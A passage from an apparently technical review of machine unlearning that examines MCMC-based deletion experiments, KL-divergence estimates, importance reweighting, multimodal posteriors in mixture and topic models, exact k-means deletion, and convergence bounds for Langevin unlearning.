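The neural network experiments date from 2021 and 2022 and used small networks. The CIFAR-10 network in the 2022 paper had two convolutional and two fully connected layers and misclassified 31% of test images before any deletion. Fu and colleagues sampled its weights with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which adds random noise to gradient steps so that the weights keep moving around the posterior. They repeated everything with a sampler that adds momentum and got similar results.

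The forget set was either 3,000 or all 5,000 of the training images from a single class. The comparison method, which the paper calls "importance sampling", runs the sampler for another 1,000 steps on the retained data after each request, without reweighting anything. The table gives the share of forget-set images that each model misclassified.

| Forget set | Original | Further sampling | Shift | Retrained |
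|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 3,000 images | 18.9% | 28.7% | 31.1% | 46.7% |
| CIFAR-10, whole class | 19.1% | 54.1% | 74.0% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 4,000 images | 17.4% | 34.9% | 35.8% | 37.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST, whole class | 17.1% | 87.3% | 98.1% | 100% |

On CIFAR-10, the shift moved the error 44% of the way to its retrained value when part of the class was deleted, and 68% when all of it was. A network retrained without the class never predicts it, but the shifted network still classified about a quarter of the deleted images correctly. On Fashion-MNIST, the shift moved the error more than 90% of the way in both cases. The shift did little damage elsewhere. After the 3,000 deletions from CIFAR-10, the test error was 31.8%, the same as after retraining.

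The membership inference test uses the confidence threshold that best separates retained images from test images, and flags any forget-set image above it as training data. It flagged 80% of the 3,000 CIFAR-10 images with the original network, 69% after the shift and 52% after retraining. When the whole class was deleted, it flagged 81%, 27% and 0%.

The figure after the shift should match the retrained network's, but Fu and colleagues treat a lower figure as better. When 4,000 images were deleted from Fashion-MNIST, the test flagged 10.9% with the original network, 10.4% after the shift and 16.1% after retraining. The paper marks 10.4% as the best result, although it is further from the retrained network's figure than the original network's was. The figures also varied so much between runs that the test provides little evidence in this case.

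A more direct comparison adds up the absolute differences between two models' class probabilities, giving a number between 0 and 2 for each image. On the 3,000 deleted CIFAR-10 images, the average difference from the retrained network fell from 0.50 to 0.35. When a whole class was deleted, the difference on that class fell from 1.42 to 0.67. With the 3,000 images deleted, the difference on the retained images fell from 0.18 to 0.17. Zero is too strict a target because two separately retrained networks would also differ somewhat, though the paper doesn't measure by how much.

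### Approximations in the shift and the samples

Some of the shortfall on CIFAR-10 may come from how the shift is computed. The formula requires the inverse of the Hessian, which is too large to store for a neural network. Fu and colleagues instead build up the product of the inverse and the forget set's gradient v by repeating

$$u_j = v + (I - cH)\,u_{j-1},$$

where H is the Hessian and c is small enough to keep cH at or below 1 in every direction. Multiplying the final u by c gives an approximation of H⁻¹v. Each step needs only the product of the Hessian with a vector, which a computer can calculate without forming the Hessian.

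The experiments used 64 steps, which is enough only in directions of high curvature. The calculation yields 48% of the correct shift where cH is 0.01 and 6% where it is 0.001. Stopping early therefore has much the same effect as damping. The calculation diverges where the curvature is negative. In *mcmc unlearning*, the notes to their published code, Fu, He and Tao tell users to adjust the scaling until the recursion converges. Convergence shows that the linear algebra worked, but the resulting model may still be far from a retrained one.

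The samples were also far from exact. Training on CIFAR-10 took 20,000 steps of 128 images each, or about 51 passes through the data. Izmailov and colleagues used the equivalent of 60 million passes for a deeper network.

Going by the step sizes in the appendix, the chain's random noise would have moved each weight by only about 0.01 in total over the sampling phase, while the prior has a standard deviation of 0.1. In directions that the data leave undetermined, the posterior is about as wide as the prior, so the samples covered only a small part of it. They probably formed a tight cluster around the weights where one training run ended.

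### An estimate of four million nats

Fu and colleagues also tried to measure the KL divergence itself. Their knowledge-removal estimator compares the unlearned and retrained distributions for the same random seed and averages the result over seeds. To fix the seed, they started both networks from the same weights, pretrained on a related dataset. For the 3,000 CIFAR-10 deletions, the estimate fell 0.2%, from 4.0795 million nats for the original network to 4.0706 million after the shift.

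The appendix explains the size of these numbers. Fu and colleagues drew 100 samples from each distribution and applied a nearest-neighbour estimator. *A New Estimator of Kullback–Leibler Divergence via Shannon Entropy* (2026) gives the usual formula, which for 100 samples from each distribution is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{d}{100} \sum_{i=1}^{100} \ln \frac{\nu_i}{\rho_i} + 0.01.$$

Here ρ_i is the distance from the i-th unlearned sample to a near neighbour among the other unlearned samples, and ν_i is the corresponding distance to the retrained samples. The formula multiplies the average log ratio by d, the number of weights. The CIFAR-10 network has about 726,000 weights if its convolutions use no padding, so four million nats corresponds to an average log ratio of 5.6. With that many weights, the nearest retrained samples were typically about 280 times as far away as the nearest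 unlearned ones.

Moving every sample by the same amount leaves the distances between them unchanged. The drop of 8,900 nats must therefore come from ν, which means the unlearned samples moved about 1.2% closer to the retrained ones. Because the estimate uses the logarithm of distance, it understates this progress, but not by enough to change the conclusion. Halving the distances to the retrained samples would have lowered the estimate by 12%.

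The drop is about four times the standard deviation across the five repeats, so the shift moved the weights slightly in the right direction. On Fashion-MNIST even this is unclear, because when 4,000 images were deleted, the estimate fell only from 351.0 to 350.3 thousand, with a standard deviation of about 5 thousand.

We can learn almost nothing about the true divergence from this estimate. *Demystifying Fixed k-Nearest Neighbor Information Estimators* (2016) proves that the bias of a closely related entropy estimator shrinks roughly as N^(−1/d), where N is the number of samples and d is the number of dimensions, here the network's parameters. Halving that factor takes 2^d times as many samples. That multiple is about a million for 20 parameters, and for this network it has more than 200,000 digits. In tests on simple binary images, *Implicit Hypothesis Testing and Divergence Preservation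 in Neural Network Representations* (2026) found that nearest-neighbour estimates were reliable between 6 and 15 dimensions and increasingly too low beyond that.

The paper also lacks a suitable baseline. It lists zero for retraining, but that is the divergence of the retrained distribution from itself. A second network retrained with different noise and a different order of images would probably end in its own tight cluster, and its estimate might also be in the millions. We therefore can't tell whether 4,070.6 thousand nats is far from what a second retraining would give. Averaging over seeds also gives only an upper bound on the divergence between the complete distributions.

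The estimator can be misleading. Further sampling, the comparison method, raised the estimate to 4,228.1 thousand nats even though it brought the predictions closer to those of the retrained network. A likely reason is that the sampler's steps get smaller over time, so later samples lie closer together. This reduces ρ and raises the estimate even if the distance to the retrained samples stays the same.

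The shift moved the forget-set error 44% of the way to its value under retraining, but moved the weights only about 1% closer to the retrained samples. This is possible because most differences in weights between two training runs have little effect on how a network classifies these images.

### When the shift saves time

The 2021 paper reports the following times for a small network on Fashion-MNIST:

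| | Variational inference | SGLD |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 337.8 s | 39.4 s |
| Unlearning | 5.0 s | 4.0 s |
| Speed-up | 68 times | 9.8 times |

The unlearning times appear to be for a single batch of 64 images. With SGLD, each batch takes about 320 Hessian-vector products, each of which takes longer than a training step. Retraining takes 10,000 training steps. Deleting the whole class of 6,000 images takes 94 batches. At four seconds per batch, that is more than six minutes, nearly ten times as long as retraining once.

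The method therefore saves time when a few requests arrive at a time and the operator must act on each immediately. With SGLD, an operator who can wait for ten full batches, or about 640 images, would do better to retrain. With variational inference, the method stays faster than retraining up to about 68 batches. Unlike reweighting, the method needs the retained data to calculate the curvature.

### Moving the samples and then reweighting them

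An operator can correct the remaining errors by importance-weighting the moved samples. Each weight is the retrained posterior's density divided by the density of the moved samples, so the weights correct both the mean and the spread. In the four-measurement example, moving the samples by 1.36 before weighting them raises the usable fraction from one in 240 million to 45%.

Statisticians had developed this combination for cross-validation before Fu and colleagues published their method. In moment matching, the operator uses the importance weights to estimate the target's mean and variance, shifts and rescales the samples to match, and recalculates the weights. This often takes several rounds, because the first weighted estimate can't lie outside the range of the original samples. *Implicitly Adaptive Importance Sampling* (2019) notes that even several rounds take much less computation than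 running full inference again. Each round evaluates the full-data posterior at every shifted sample (Riha et al.), but it needs no gradients.

Chang, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Perturbative adaptive importance sampling for Bayesian LOO cross-validation*, let each sample move by a different amount. One of their transformations moves a sample against the gradient of the deleted example's log-likelihood:

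$$\theta_s' = \theta_s - h\,\nabla \ln p(D_f \mid \theta_s).$$

In the four-measurement example, this moves each sample down by h(10 − θ_s), so lower samples move further and the distribution widens. With h = 0.25, the mean is the correct 1.5, but the variance is 0.31 instead of 0.25. Importance weights correct the variance and leave an effective sample size of 98% of the original.

Chang and colleagues tested several transformations on classification, count and survival models, deleting one observation at a time. No single transformation was best everywhere, but together they nearly eliminated the need to refit. Calculating the weights exactly requires going through the whole dataset for every moved sample, which takes a lot of computation when the dataset is large.

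Models with many parameters remain a problem even after a perfect shift, because the importance weights must still correct the samples' spread in every direction. With 1,000 parameters, deleting a random tenth of the data would leave only about one usable sample in 500. Stretching the samples to match the new spread would solve this if the posterior were exactly Gaussian, but in a neural network, small errors in the stretch would again multiply across the parameters.

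*Forget-SVGD* (Gong, Simeone and colleagues, 2021) avoids importance weights by continuing to move the samples. The method is for models trained jointly by several devices that each keep their own data, and it represents the posterior by a set of parameter settings called particles. After a deletion request, the device whose data must be deleted updates the particles with gradient steps, alternating with rounds of communication with a server. The particles can move by different amounts, so their spread can change, but the operator must run an iterative procedure again instead of applying one correction.

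## What do several modes do to deletion?

A Gaussian mixture model assumes that the data come from several Gaussian clusters with unknown centres. Its posterior has several modes even for simple data, because the numbering of the clusters is arbitrary. Swapping the centres of clusters 1 and 2 changes the parameters but not the probability of any data. There are k! ways to number k clusters, so with four clusters every solution appears 24 times.

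The likelihood of the forget set doesn't depend on how the clusters are numbered, so if the prior treats all clusters alike, each of these copies holds 1/24 of the probability both before and after deletion. A sampler that stays in one copy is ln 24, or 3.2 nats, away from the full posterior, but it still predicts correctly because predictions don't depend on the numbering either.

Averaging the parameters does cause trouble, because over all 24 copies every centre has the same average position, somewhere in the middle of the data. MCU, the candidate-set algorithm, can return the weighted average of its samples, which would be useless here. This problem is called label switching. Because of it, *Latent Dirichlet allocation*, a set of lecture notes on models of text, recommends using only the single most probable sample. That is stricter than necessary for predictions, which don't depend on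 how the centres are numbered, so an operator can average them over all the samples.

### One deletion can change the clustering

Other modes correspond to different ways of grouping the data. *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples* (2022) gives an example with k-means, an algorithm that looks for the k centres that minimise the total squared distance from each data point to its nearest centre. The data form three groups on a line, but k is two, so two of the groups must share a centre. One outlier in the first batch changes which two groups share a centre, and further training on more data does not undo this.

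The same thing can happen to a posterior. Suppose there are 100 readings at each of −1, 0 and 1, and the model has two equally common clusters, each with a standard deviation of 0.24. The model can group the readings at 0 with those at −1, which puts the centres at −0.5 and 1, or with those at 1, which puts the centres at −1 and 0.5. By symmetry, each grouping has half the probability.

Deleting one reading at 1 leaves the total squared distance at 50 for the left grouping but lowers it to 49.75 for the right one. Dividing the difference by twice the variance gives about 2.2 nats. This makes the right grouping nine times as probable as the left, so deleting one reading in 300 has changed the split from 50/50 to 90/10.

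This changes the predictions too. The probability density of a new reading at 0.5 rises from 0.46 to 0.76.

The table compares several results of unlearning with the retrained posterior.

| Result of unlearning | KL, unlearned to retrained | KL, retrained to unlearned |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior unchanged | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| Best single shift of all samples | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| One Gaussian on the right grouping | 0.11 | about 65 |
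| One Gaussian on the left grouping | 2.30 | about 580 |
| Samples from both groupings, correctly reweighted | 0 | 0 |

A shift can't help, because the modes are already almost in the right places and only their probabilities are wrong. The best shift moves a centre by less than 0.002. Variational inference with a single Gaussian has to fit one grouping during training, before anyone knows which grouping a later deletion will favour.

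Weighting samples from the right grouping by 1.8 and those from the left by 0.2 corrects the split, with an effective sample size of 61% of the number drawn. With 100 independent samples, the estimated share of the right grouping would typically be between 88% and 92%. If all the samples came from one grouping, however, the weights would not show that the other mode was missing.

Running several MCMC chains from different starting points helps find both modes but doesn't give their probabilities. If seven of ten chains start in the right grouping and none crosses over, 70% of the samples come from that grouping. The weights then turn this 70/30 split into about 95/5 instead of the correct 90/10.

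All this assumes that the posterior is the target. Many operators instead fit mixtures by expectation-maximisation (EM), which returns one setting of the parameters. EM alternates between estimating how strongly each reading belongs to each cluster and recalculating the centres as weighted averages. In the example, it ends in the left or right grouping depending on where it starts. Removing one reading hardly changes which starting points lead to which grouping, so about half of the retrained models would still end in each. An unlearning method that produced the 90/10 split would be 0.37 nats from the retrained distribution, while one that left the split unchanged would be nearly correct.

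### When a cluster loses all its data

Deletion can also empty a cluster. Suppose a mixture has four well-separated clusters of 500 points each. The points in each cluster have variance 1, and each centre has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1, so the posterior precision of each centre is 501 in every direction. If we delete all the points in one cluster and keep its centre as a separate, unused component, that centre's precision should fall to 1 and its mean should return to 0. A single influence-function update divides by the old precision, so it moves the centre only 1/501 of the way to 0.

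Retraining would probably move the deleted cluster's centre onto one of the three remaining clusters. If the model requires all four clusters to be equally common, an unused one wastes a quarter of the probability. Moving its centre onto another cluster doubles the density at that cluster's 500 points, which raises the log-likelihood by 500 ln 2, or 347 nats. This gives three possible new groupings, each with the centre far from where it was before the deletion.

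### Two tests with little multimodality

Fu and colleagues tested their shift on a mixture with this prior and equally common clusters. The data were 2,000 two-dimensional points in four clusters. They deleted 400 points from each of two clusters, four at a time. The 2021 paper did the same with variational inference.

For this mixture test, the unlearned and retrained distributions were compared using plots, and neither paper reports a distance between them. The plots in the 2021 paper show the centres before unlearning, after unlearning and after retraining. For the MCMC methods, they also show the draws from the last 500 training steps. The unlearned centres were close to the retrained ones, and unlearning was much faster than retraining.

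Centres that look close to the retrained ones are weak evidence here that unlearning matched retraining. If each cluster had 500 points and the 400 deletions were random, retraining would typically move a centre by only about 0.13, while the points around it have a standard deviation of 1. The original centres would then also look close to the retrained ones.

The plots also make it hard to judge the spread. With 100 points left, the standard deviation of a centre's posterior should rise from 0.045 to 0.10, but a shift leaves it at 0.045. This error alone produces a divergence of 1.6 nats, even when both centres are in the right place. An error of 0.1 in one coordinate adds another half a nat, though it is barely visible at the scale of the data. The test also left points in every cluster, and 500 consecutive draws from one chain are unlikely to show how much probability other groupings have.

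Nguyen and colleagues describe one of their variational tests as bimodal. Its full posterior is an equal mixture of two Gaussians with means 0 and 2, both with standard deviation 1. They chose the forget set's likelihood, 1 + exp(2θ − 2), so that exact deletion leaves only the Gaussian at 0.

| | Mean | Standard deviation | KL to correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variational fit before deletion | 1.004 | 1.390 | 0.64 |
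| Evidence upper bound | 0.060 | 1.000 | 0.002 |
| Reverse KL | 0.062 | 1.018 | 0.002 |
| Correct answer | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Both methods did very well, but this posterior has only one peak. An equal mixture of two Gaussians with the same spread has two peaks only if their means are more than two standard deviations apart. At exactly two, the peaks merge into one flat-topped peak, which a single Gaussian fits closely.

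If the second mean were 10 instead of 2, with the likelihood adjusted to match, the posterior would be truly bimodal, and a variational Gaussian would settle on one of the peaks. If it settled at 0, deletion would correctly leave it there. If it settled at 10, dividing by the forget set's likelihood would give a distribution centred at 5, where neither the full nor the retrained posterior has any appreciable probability. That distribution is about 13 nats from the correct answer.

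### Exact deletion for k-means

Clustering algorithms can avoid the problem by storing how they computed their result. *Making AI Forget You* (Ginart, Guan and colleagues, 2019) introduces two versions of k-means that support exact unlearning.

Both build on Lloyd's algorithm, the standard method for k-means. It assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of the points assigned to it, and repeats. It can stop at different local minima depending on its starting centres. The usual way to choose these is k-means++, which picks data points at random and favours those far from the centres already chosen.

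The first version, Q-k-means, rounds the centres to a randomly placed grid after each iteration and stores every step. When a deletion request arrives, the operator checks whether removing the point would have changed any rounded centre. If not, the run would have taken the same steps to the same local minimum, so the centres can stay. If a rounded centre would have changed, or the point was one of the starting centres, the operator retrains.

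The other version, DC-k-means, splits the data at random into parts, clusters each part and then clusters the centres. Deleting a point requires reclustering only that point's part and the centres.

Ginart and colleagues timed training followed by 1,000 deletions and compared this with retraining ordinary k-means after every deletion request. The table shows four of their six datasets. Relative loss is each version's final loss compared with that of ordinary k-means.

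| Dataset | Points | Dimensions | Q-k-means speed-up | Q-k-means relative loss | DC-k-means speed-up | DC-k-means relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell types | 12,009 | 10 | 163× | 1.16 | 16× | 1.44 |
| MNIST digits | 60,000 | 784 | 2.2× | 1.11 | 25× | 1.01 |
| Synthetic Gaussian mixture | 100,000 | 25 | 526× | 1.02 | 34× | 1.00 |
| Botnet traffic | 1,018,298 | 115 | 584× | 1.02 | 71× | 1.12 |

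Rounding works best when there are many points and few dimensions, because removing one point from a large average rarely changes which grid point the average rounds to. Deletion is exact only for these modified algorithms. An operator who used ordinary k-means would need to retrain with one of them, and would sometimes get worse clusters.

The starting centres need less work. *Machine Unlearning of Federated Clusters* (2022) repeats the k-means++ step only if a deleted point is one of the chosen centres. If a random draw selected some other point, the deletion doesn't change the remaining points' relative chances of being selected.

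Subtracting a point from an average is also easy. *From Adaptive Query Release to Machine Unlearning* (2023) treats each update in Lloyd's algorithm as a linear query, which is an average over examples, so its general unlearning method applies to k-means. But subtracting a point from only the final centres isn't enough, because without it the earlier centres would also have been different and other points might have joined other clusters.

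*Machine Unlearning for Federated Socially Fair k-Means Clustering* (Reddy, S K and colleagues, 2026) deals with several modes by replaying the training run with the same random seed. The aim is to find centres that fit two demographic groups about equally well, using data held by separate clients, which might be hospitals that keep their own records. Deleting one record changes the weight of every other record in its group, even at hospitals that received no deletion request. All 810 comparisons in the main experiments matched retraining exactly.

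The time saved depends on how much of the original run the operator can reuse. When a whole client withdrew and the model consisted only of starting centres, replay was 35.8 times as fast as retraining. With one round of refinement it was 2.4 times as fast, and with two rounds 1.7 times. When individual records were deleted, the gain was only about 6%, because every refinement round has to reassign all the retained records.

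Replay also handles empty clusters correctly. In Reddy and colleagues' algorithm, an empty cluster keeps its centre from the previous round. Editing only the final model could therefore leave a centre computed from deleted data. Replay also recalculates the earlier rounds, so the centre comes from retained data.

Matching retraining exactly can expose other people's data. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (2026) considers an attacker who controls some points on a line, deletes them one at a time and sees the two k-means centres after each deletion. A deletion may make another person's point switch clusters. Each centre is the mean of its cluster's points, so an attacker who can work out the cluster sizes can calculate that point's value from the change in the centres.

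Adding noise can limit this leak. *Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms* (2026) proves that an existing algorithm for k-median, which minimises distances instead of squared distances, is differentially private and can handle deletions.

### Topic models

Topic models describe each document as a mixture of topics, where a topic is a probability distribution over words. Every word in a document has a hidden topic, so the posterior covers an enormous number of possible ways to assign topics to words.

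A common way to sample it is collapsed Gibbs sampling, which redraws the topic of one word at a time given all the others. Carpenter explains in *Integrating Out Multinomial Parameters in Latent Dirichlet Allocation and Naive Bayes* that the sampler is "collapsed" because it integrates out the topics' word probabilities. It keeps counts of how often each word has each topic and updates them after every draw.

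Subtracting a deleted document's words from the counts can leave some of its influence behind, because the sampler drew the topics of the retained words while that document was still counted. Suppose "bank" appears in one retained document where its topic is unclear. Elsewhere the sampler has assigned "bank" to finance nine times and to rivers once, so if the two topics are otherwise equally likely, the unclear "bank" has a 90% chance of being assigned to finance. If eight of the nine finance uses were in the deleted document, that chance should fall to 50%. But subtracting the counts doesn't change the topic already assigned to the unclear "bank", which stays in place until the sampler draws a new one.

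Reweighting would correct this in principle, but integrating out the word probabilities makes the documents depend on one another. So the operator has to divide by the likelihood of the deleted document given the retained documents and their assigned topics. For a document of 100 words and a model with 20 topics, that likelihood is a sum over 20¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹³⁰, possible topic assignments, so the operator has to approximate it.

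*Provable unlearning in topic modeling and downstream tasks* (Wei, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) avoids sampling by assuming that every topic has an anchor word that appears in no other topic. Training counts which words occur together, finds the anchor words and then expresses every other word as a mixture of them, which is a convex problem once the anchor words are fixed. To delete documents, the method subtracts their counts, keeps the old anchor words, adjusts the mixtures with a Newton step and adds noise to hide the remaining error.

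The choice of anchor words is the part that could jump to a different solution, and the proof avoids this by keeping the forget set small. With m documents and r equally common topics, it allows at most

$$0.001\,\frac{m}{r^2}\,\epsilon_0\,(\gamma p)^3$$

deletions, where ε₀ is the error allowed in the trained model and γp measures how distinct the topics are. For a million documents and 20 topics, this is 2.5 documents multiplied by factors that are normally below 1. The guarantee may therefore not cover even one deletion at that size, although the method might still work well beyond it.

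### Symmetry in neural networks

Neural networks have the same kind of symmetry as mixture models. Reordering the units in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves every output unchanged. The network in Rawat and colleagues' sine-wave experiment has 50 hidden units, and so 50!, or about 3 × 10⁶⁴, equivalent orderings. A sampler that covers only one ordering is 148 nats from the full posterior but makes the same predictions.

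Many networks also have a continuous symmetry. If a hidden unit outputs its input when positive and zero otherwise, doubling the weights into it and halving the weights out of it leaves the network's output unchanged. A Gaussian prior does not make all these equivalent weight settings equally probable, but deletion does not change their relative probabilities, because it divides each one's probability by the likelihood of the forget set, which is the same for all of them.

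Different modes therefore matter only if they give different predictions. In Jordan's experiments, networks trained with different seeds disagreed on about 5% of test images. If such networks lie in different modes, deletion could move probability between them, as it did between the two groupings of the 300 readings.

It is hard to tell whether a sampler has covered these modes. In 2021, Izmailov and colleagues compared their three chains using R̂, a statistic that is close to 1 when the differences between chains are no larger than the variation within each. On CIFAR-10, about 91% of the predicted probabilities had an R̂ below 1.1. R̂ was much larger for some weights, which showed that the chains were sampling different distributions over the weights.

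Different orderings of the hidden units could explain this, because they would make the weights differ without affecting the predictions. But chains can also agree because they all missed the same modes.

Other research suggests that the modes may be less separate than they appear. *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs* (Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues, 2018) found curved paths between separately trained networks along which the loss stayed low. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) reordered the hidden units of one network to match another's. For sufficiently wide image classifiers, the loss then rose almost not at all along the straight line between the two sets of weights.

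A connected posterior would be easier to explore, but it wouldn't make a single Gaussian or a single shift accurate. Neither can follow the shape of a long curved region, and deletion can still make one end more probable than the other. Low loss along a path is also a poor guide to how much probability lies around it, because that depends on the region's width as well as the height of the density.

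### Are matching predictions enough?

An operator who cares only about predictions may not need to get the modes' probabilities exactly right. Suppose a network's posterior has two modes that disagree on 5% of test images, and deletion should change their probabilities from 50/50 to 90/10. If both modes predict confidently and agree on all other images, leaving the split at 50/50 causes an error of 0.4 in the averaged class probabilities on the disputed images and none elsewhere. The average total variation is then 0.02, well below the 0.074 that Izmailov and colleagues measured between their chains, even though the divergence between the weight distributions is 0.51 nats.

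This estimate is encouraging for ordinary test images, but the forget set isn't a random sample of them. Deletion lowers the probability of the modes that fitted the forget set best, so the errors are likely to be larger on the forget set and similar examples. In the clustering example, moving probability between the modes changed the predicted density at 0.5 by more than half.

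## Does noisy training on the retained data reach the retrained distribution?

Reweighting and shifting both reuse samples that the operator drew before the deletion request. The operator can instead continue sampling with only the retained data, which Chien and colleagues call Langevin unlearning. Each step moves the model towards the retrained distribution, and given enough time the noise can also move it between modes.

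The method applies to models trained by noisy gradient descent. If f is the average loss on the training data, each step is

$$\theta_{k+1} = \Pi_R\Big(\theta_k - \eta\,\nabla f(\theta_k) + \sqrt{2\eta\sigma^2}\;W_k\Big).$$

Here η is the step size, W_k is a fresh vector of standard Gaussian noise, and σ sets the noise strength. If a step leaves the ball of radius R around the origin, Π_R returns the weights to the nearest point inside it. To delete data, the operator replaces f with the average loss on the updated dataset and runs K more steps from the current weights. In the formal setting, another record replaces the deleted one, so the dataset stays the same size.

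For any loss with a continuous gradient, Chien and colleagues prove that the distribution of the weights converges to the same stationary distribution wherever training starts. Even if the loss has many minima, the noise eventually takes the weights to all of them, and the stationary distribution describes how often they visit each. With very small steps, its density is proportional to exp(−f(θ)/σ²) inside the ball, which is the density of a Gibbs distribution with temperature λ = σ².

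In the four-measurement example, after the 10 is deleted, the total loss, including the prior, has gradient 4θ − 6. With a step size of 0.05, each step moves the mean a fifth of the remaining distance to 1.5 and adds noise of variance 0.1. The last column gives the KL divergence to the distribution that retraining with the same algorithm would reach.

| Steps | Mean | Variance | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
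| 0 | 3.20 | 0.229 | 5.21 |
| 5 | 2.06 | 0.273 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 1.68 | 0.277 | 0.06 |
| 20 | 1.52 | 0.278 | 0.0007 |

Because the step size is fixed, the variance settles at 0.278 instead of the posterior's 0.25. This bias is only 0.003 nats, and retraining with the same algorithm would produce it too.

Twenty steps are enough here, but a new run from θ = 0 would be just as fast, because 0 is 1.5 from the target and the old mean is 1.7 away. Starting from the trained model saves time only when the old mean is closer to the new target than a fresh starting point is.

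### The log-Sobolev constant

Let g_K be the larger of the two Rényi divergences of order α between the unlearned and retrained distributions after K steps. For a strongly convex loss, Chien and colleagues prove that

$$g_K \le g_0\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{2\eta\sigma^2}{\alpha C}\,K\right).$$

The gap therefore shrinks exponentially, at a rate that depends on C, the log-Sobolev constant of the target distribution ν. It is a number for which every other distribution ρ satisfies

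$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho \,\|\, \nu) \le \frac{C}{2}\;\mathbb{E}_\rho\left\|\nabla \ln\frac{\rho(\theta)}{\nu(\theta)}\right\|^2.$$

The right-hand side measures how steeply the ratio of the two densities changes from place to place. Noisy gradient descent evens out these changes, and the divergence falls faster when they are steeper. If C is small, any distribution far from the target must have a ratio that changes steeply somewhere, so the divergence falls quickly. For a Gaussian, C can be as small as the variance.

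Two separate valleys make C very large. Suppose the current distribution has 90% of its probability in the right-hand valley and 10% in the left-hand one, while the target has half in each. The ratio of current to target density is then 1.8 throughout the right-hand valley and 0.2 throughout the left-hand one. It changes only on the ridge between them, where there is almost no probability, so its average squared slope is close to zero. The KL divergence is still 0.37 nats, so the inequality can hold only if C is very large.

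### How long it takes to cross a barrier

C depends on how long the weights take to cross the ridge. That time grows roughly as exp(barrier/temperature), where the barrier is the height of the lowest pass above the valley floor. Multiplying the two-valley loss by 10 gives a barrier of 10. At temperature 1, the crossing time is about e¹⁰, or 22,000. At temperature 0.5, it is about e²⁰, or 5 × 10⁸, so halving the temperature makes crossing about 22,000 times slower.

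The table shows the share of probability on the right as a 90/10 split moves towards an even one. Time is scaled so that the average crossing time equals exp(barrier/temperature).

| Time | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 86.5% | 90.0% |
| 10,000 | 66.1% | 90.0% |
| 50,000 | 50.4% | 90.0% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 50.0% | 50.6% |

Even a low barrier can be impassable for a network. With 50,000 training examples, the ordinary posterior corresponds to σ² = 1/50,000, because Bayes' rule uses the total loss and f is the average loss. A barrier of 0.01 in the average loss is then 500 times the temperature, and the crossing time is around 10²¹⁷. Low-loss paths between trained networks suggest that some barriers are lower than this, but nobody knows how low the barriers are between the modes that matter for a particular deletion.

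When models cross between valleys slowly, retraining can also miss the stationary distribution. If training at temperature 0.5 lasts 50,000 units of time, a retrained model has almost no chance of changing valleys. If the random starts are again split 80/20, continuing to train on the retained data matches actual retraining, because both leave the models split 80/20, but neither reaches the stationary distribution. Chien and colleagues account for training that stops early by adding the remaining distance from the stationary distribution to their bound. With valleys like these, that distance stays large for any realistic training time.

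### Starting close to the target

Langevin unlearning is faster than retraining in theory because the trained model usually starts close to the target. For a strongly convex loss with curvature at least m and gradients no longer than M, replacing S of the n examples gives a starting gap of at most

$$g_0 \le \frac{4\alpha S^2 M^2}{m\,\sigma^2 n^2}.$$

Doubling the dataset divides this bound by four, and deleting ten examples at once multiplies it by 100. If the starting gap is already below the tolerance, the operator doesn't need to do anything.

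The number of steps depends on the logarithm of the starting gap, so the saving is smaller than it may appear from the formula. For example, if retraining starts from a gap of 1, unlearning starts from the trained model at a gap of 10⁻⁶, and the tolerance is 10⁻⁸, unlearning takes a quarter as many steps.

The starting gap also shrinks as 1/n² for non-convex losses, as long as σ stays fixed. Showing this doesn't require the log-Sobolev constant. If replacing one example changes that example's loss by at most F at any setting of the weights, then the average loss changes by at most F/n, and the log density of the stationary distribution changes by at most 2F/(σ²n). Chien and colleagues use 2F/(σ²n) itself as the bound on the Rényi divergence, which gives a gap of order 1/n. A standard result from differential privacy bounds the divergence by α/2 times the square of 2F/(σ²n), which gives 1/n².

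This argument fails at the temperature of the posterior, σ² = 1/n, where the log density can change by 2F however large the dataset is. That is how deleting one of 300 readings could turn an even split between two clusterings into 90/10. The trained model is close to the target within each mode, but the modes have the wrong weights, and only crossings between modes can correct them. With σ² = 0.1, the same deletion would change the split only to about 52/48, because each reading would count a thirtieth as much as in Bayes' rule.

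A higher temperature therefore makes deletion easier by weakening the influence of every example, but it also worsens the model's fit to the data. If the loss is quadratic around its minimum, the noise adds σ²/2 to the average loss for each direction that the data determine. At σ = 0.03, a value Chien and colleagues used in their experiments, 1,000 such directions would add 0.45. With 10,000 directions, keeping the increase to 0.1 requires σ² = 1/50,000, which is the posterior's own temperature for a dataset of 50,000. A large network may therefore be unable to keep both its accuracy and the small starting gap.

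### Why the experiments stop at logistic regression

Chien and colleagues tested only logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, a strongly convex problem. The models learned either to distinguish handwritten 3s from 8s, using 11,982 training images, or to classify CIFAR-10 images from the features of a public network. For values of ε from 0.1 to 5, deleting one example took a single step and gave accuracy similar to retraining for 10,000 steps. However, the retrained models started from weights with a mean of 1,000, and a closer start would have needed fewer steps.

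For 100 deletions at ε = 1, the number of steps depended on the noise and rose to about 2,500. Langevin unlearning needed 40% fewer steps than Descent-to-Delete, an earlier method for strongly convex losses, when the operator deleted 20 examples at a time, but it could need more with batches of five. This is partly because smaller batches mean more requests, and the bound for each request at order α depends on the bound for the previous request at order 2α. After ten requests, the chain of bounds reaches an order about a thousand times as high, where the divergence is larger.

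A companion paper by Chien, Wang and colleagues (2024), *Certified Machine Unlearning via Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent*, avoids this doubling by tracking the largest possible distance between two training runs, so its bound grows only linearly with the number of requests. It also covers training in small batches, whereas the original method computes each gradient on the full dataset. But the analysis requires a convex loss, so it doesn't apply to neural networks.

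In theory, the original guarantee does cover networks with smooth activation functions, and the operator can enforce the limit on gradients by clipping them. The difficulty is its bound on the log-Sobolev constant for non-convex losses:

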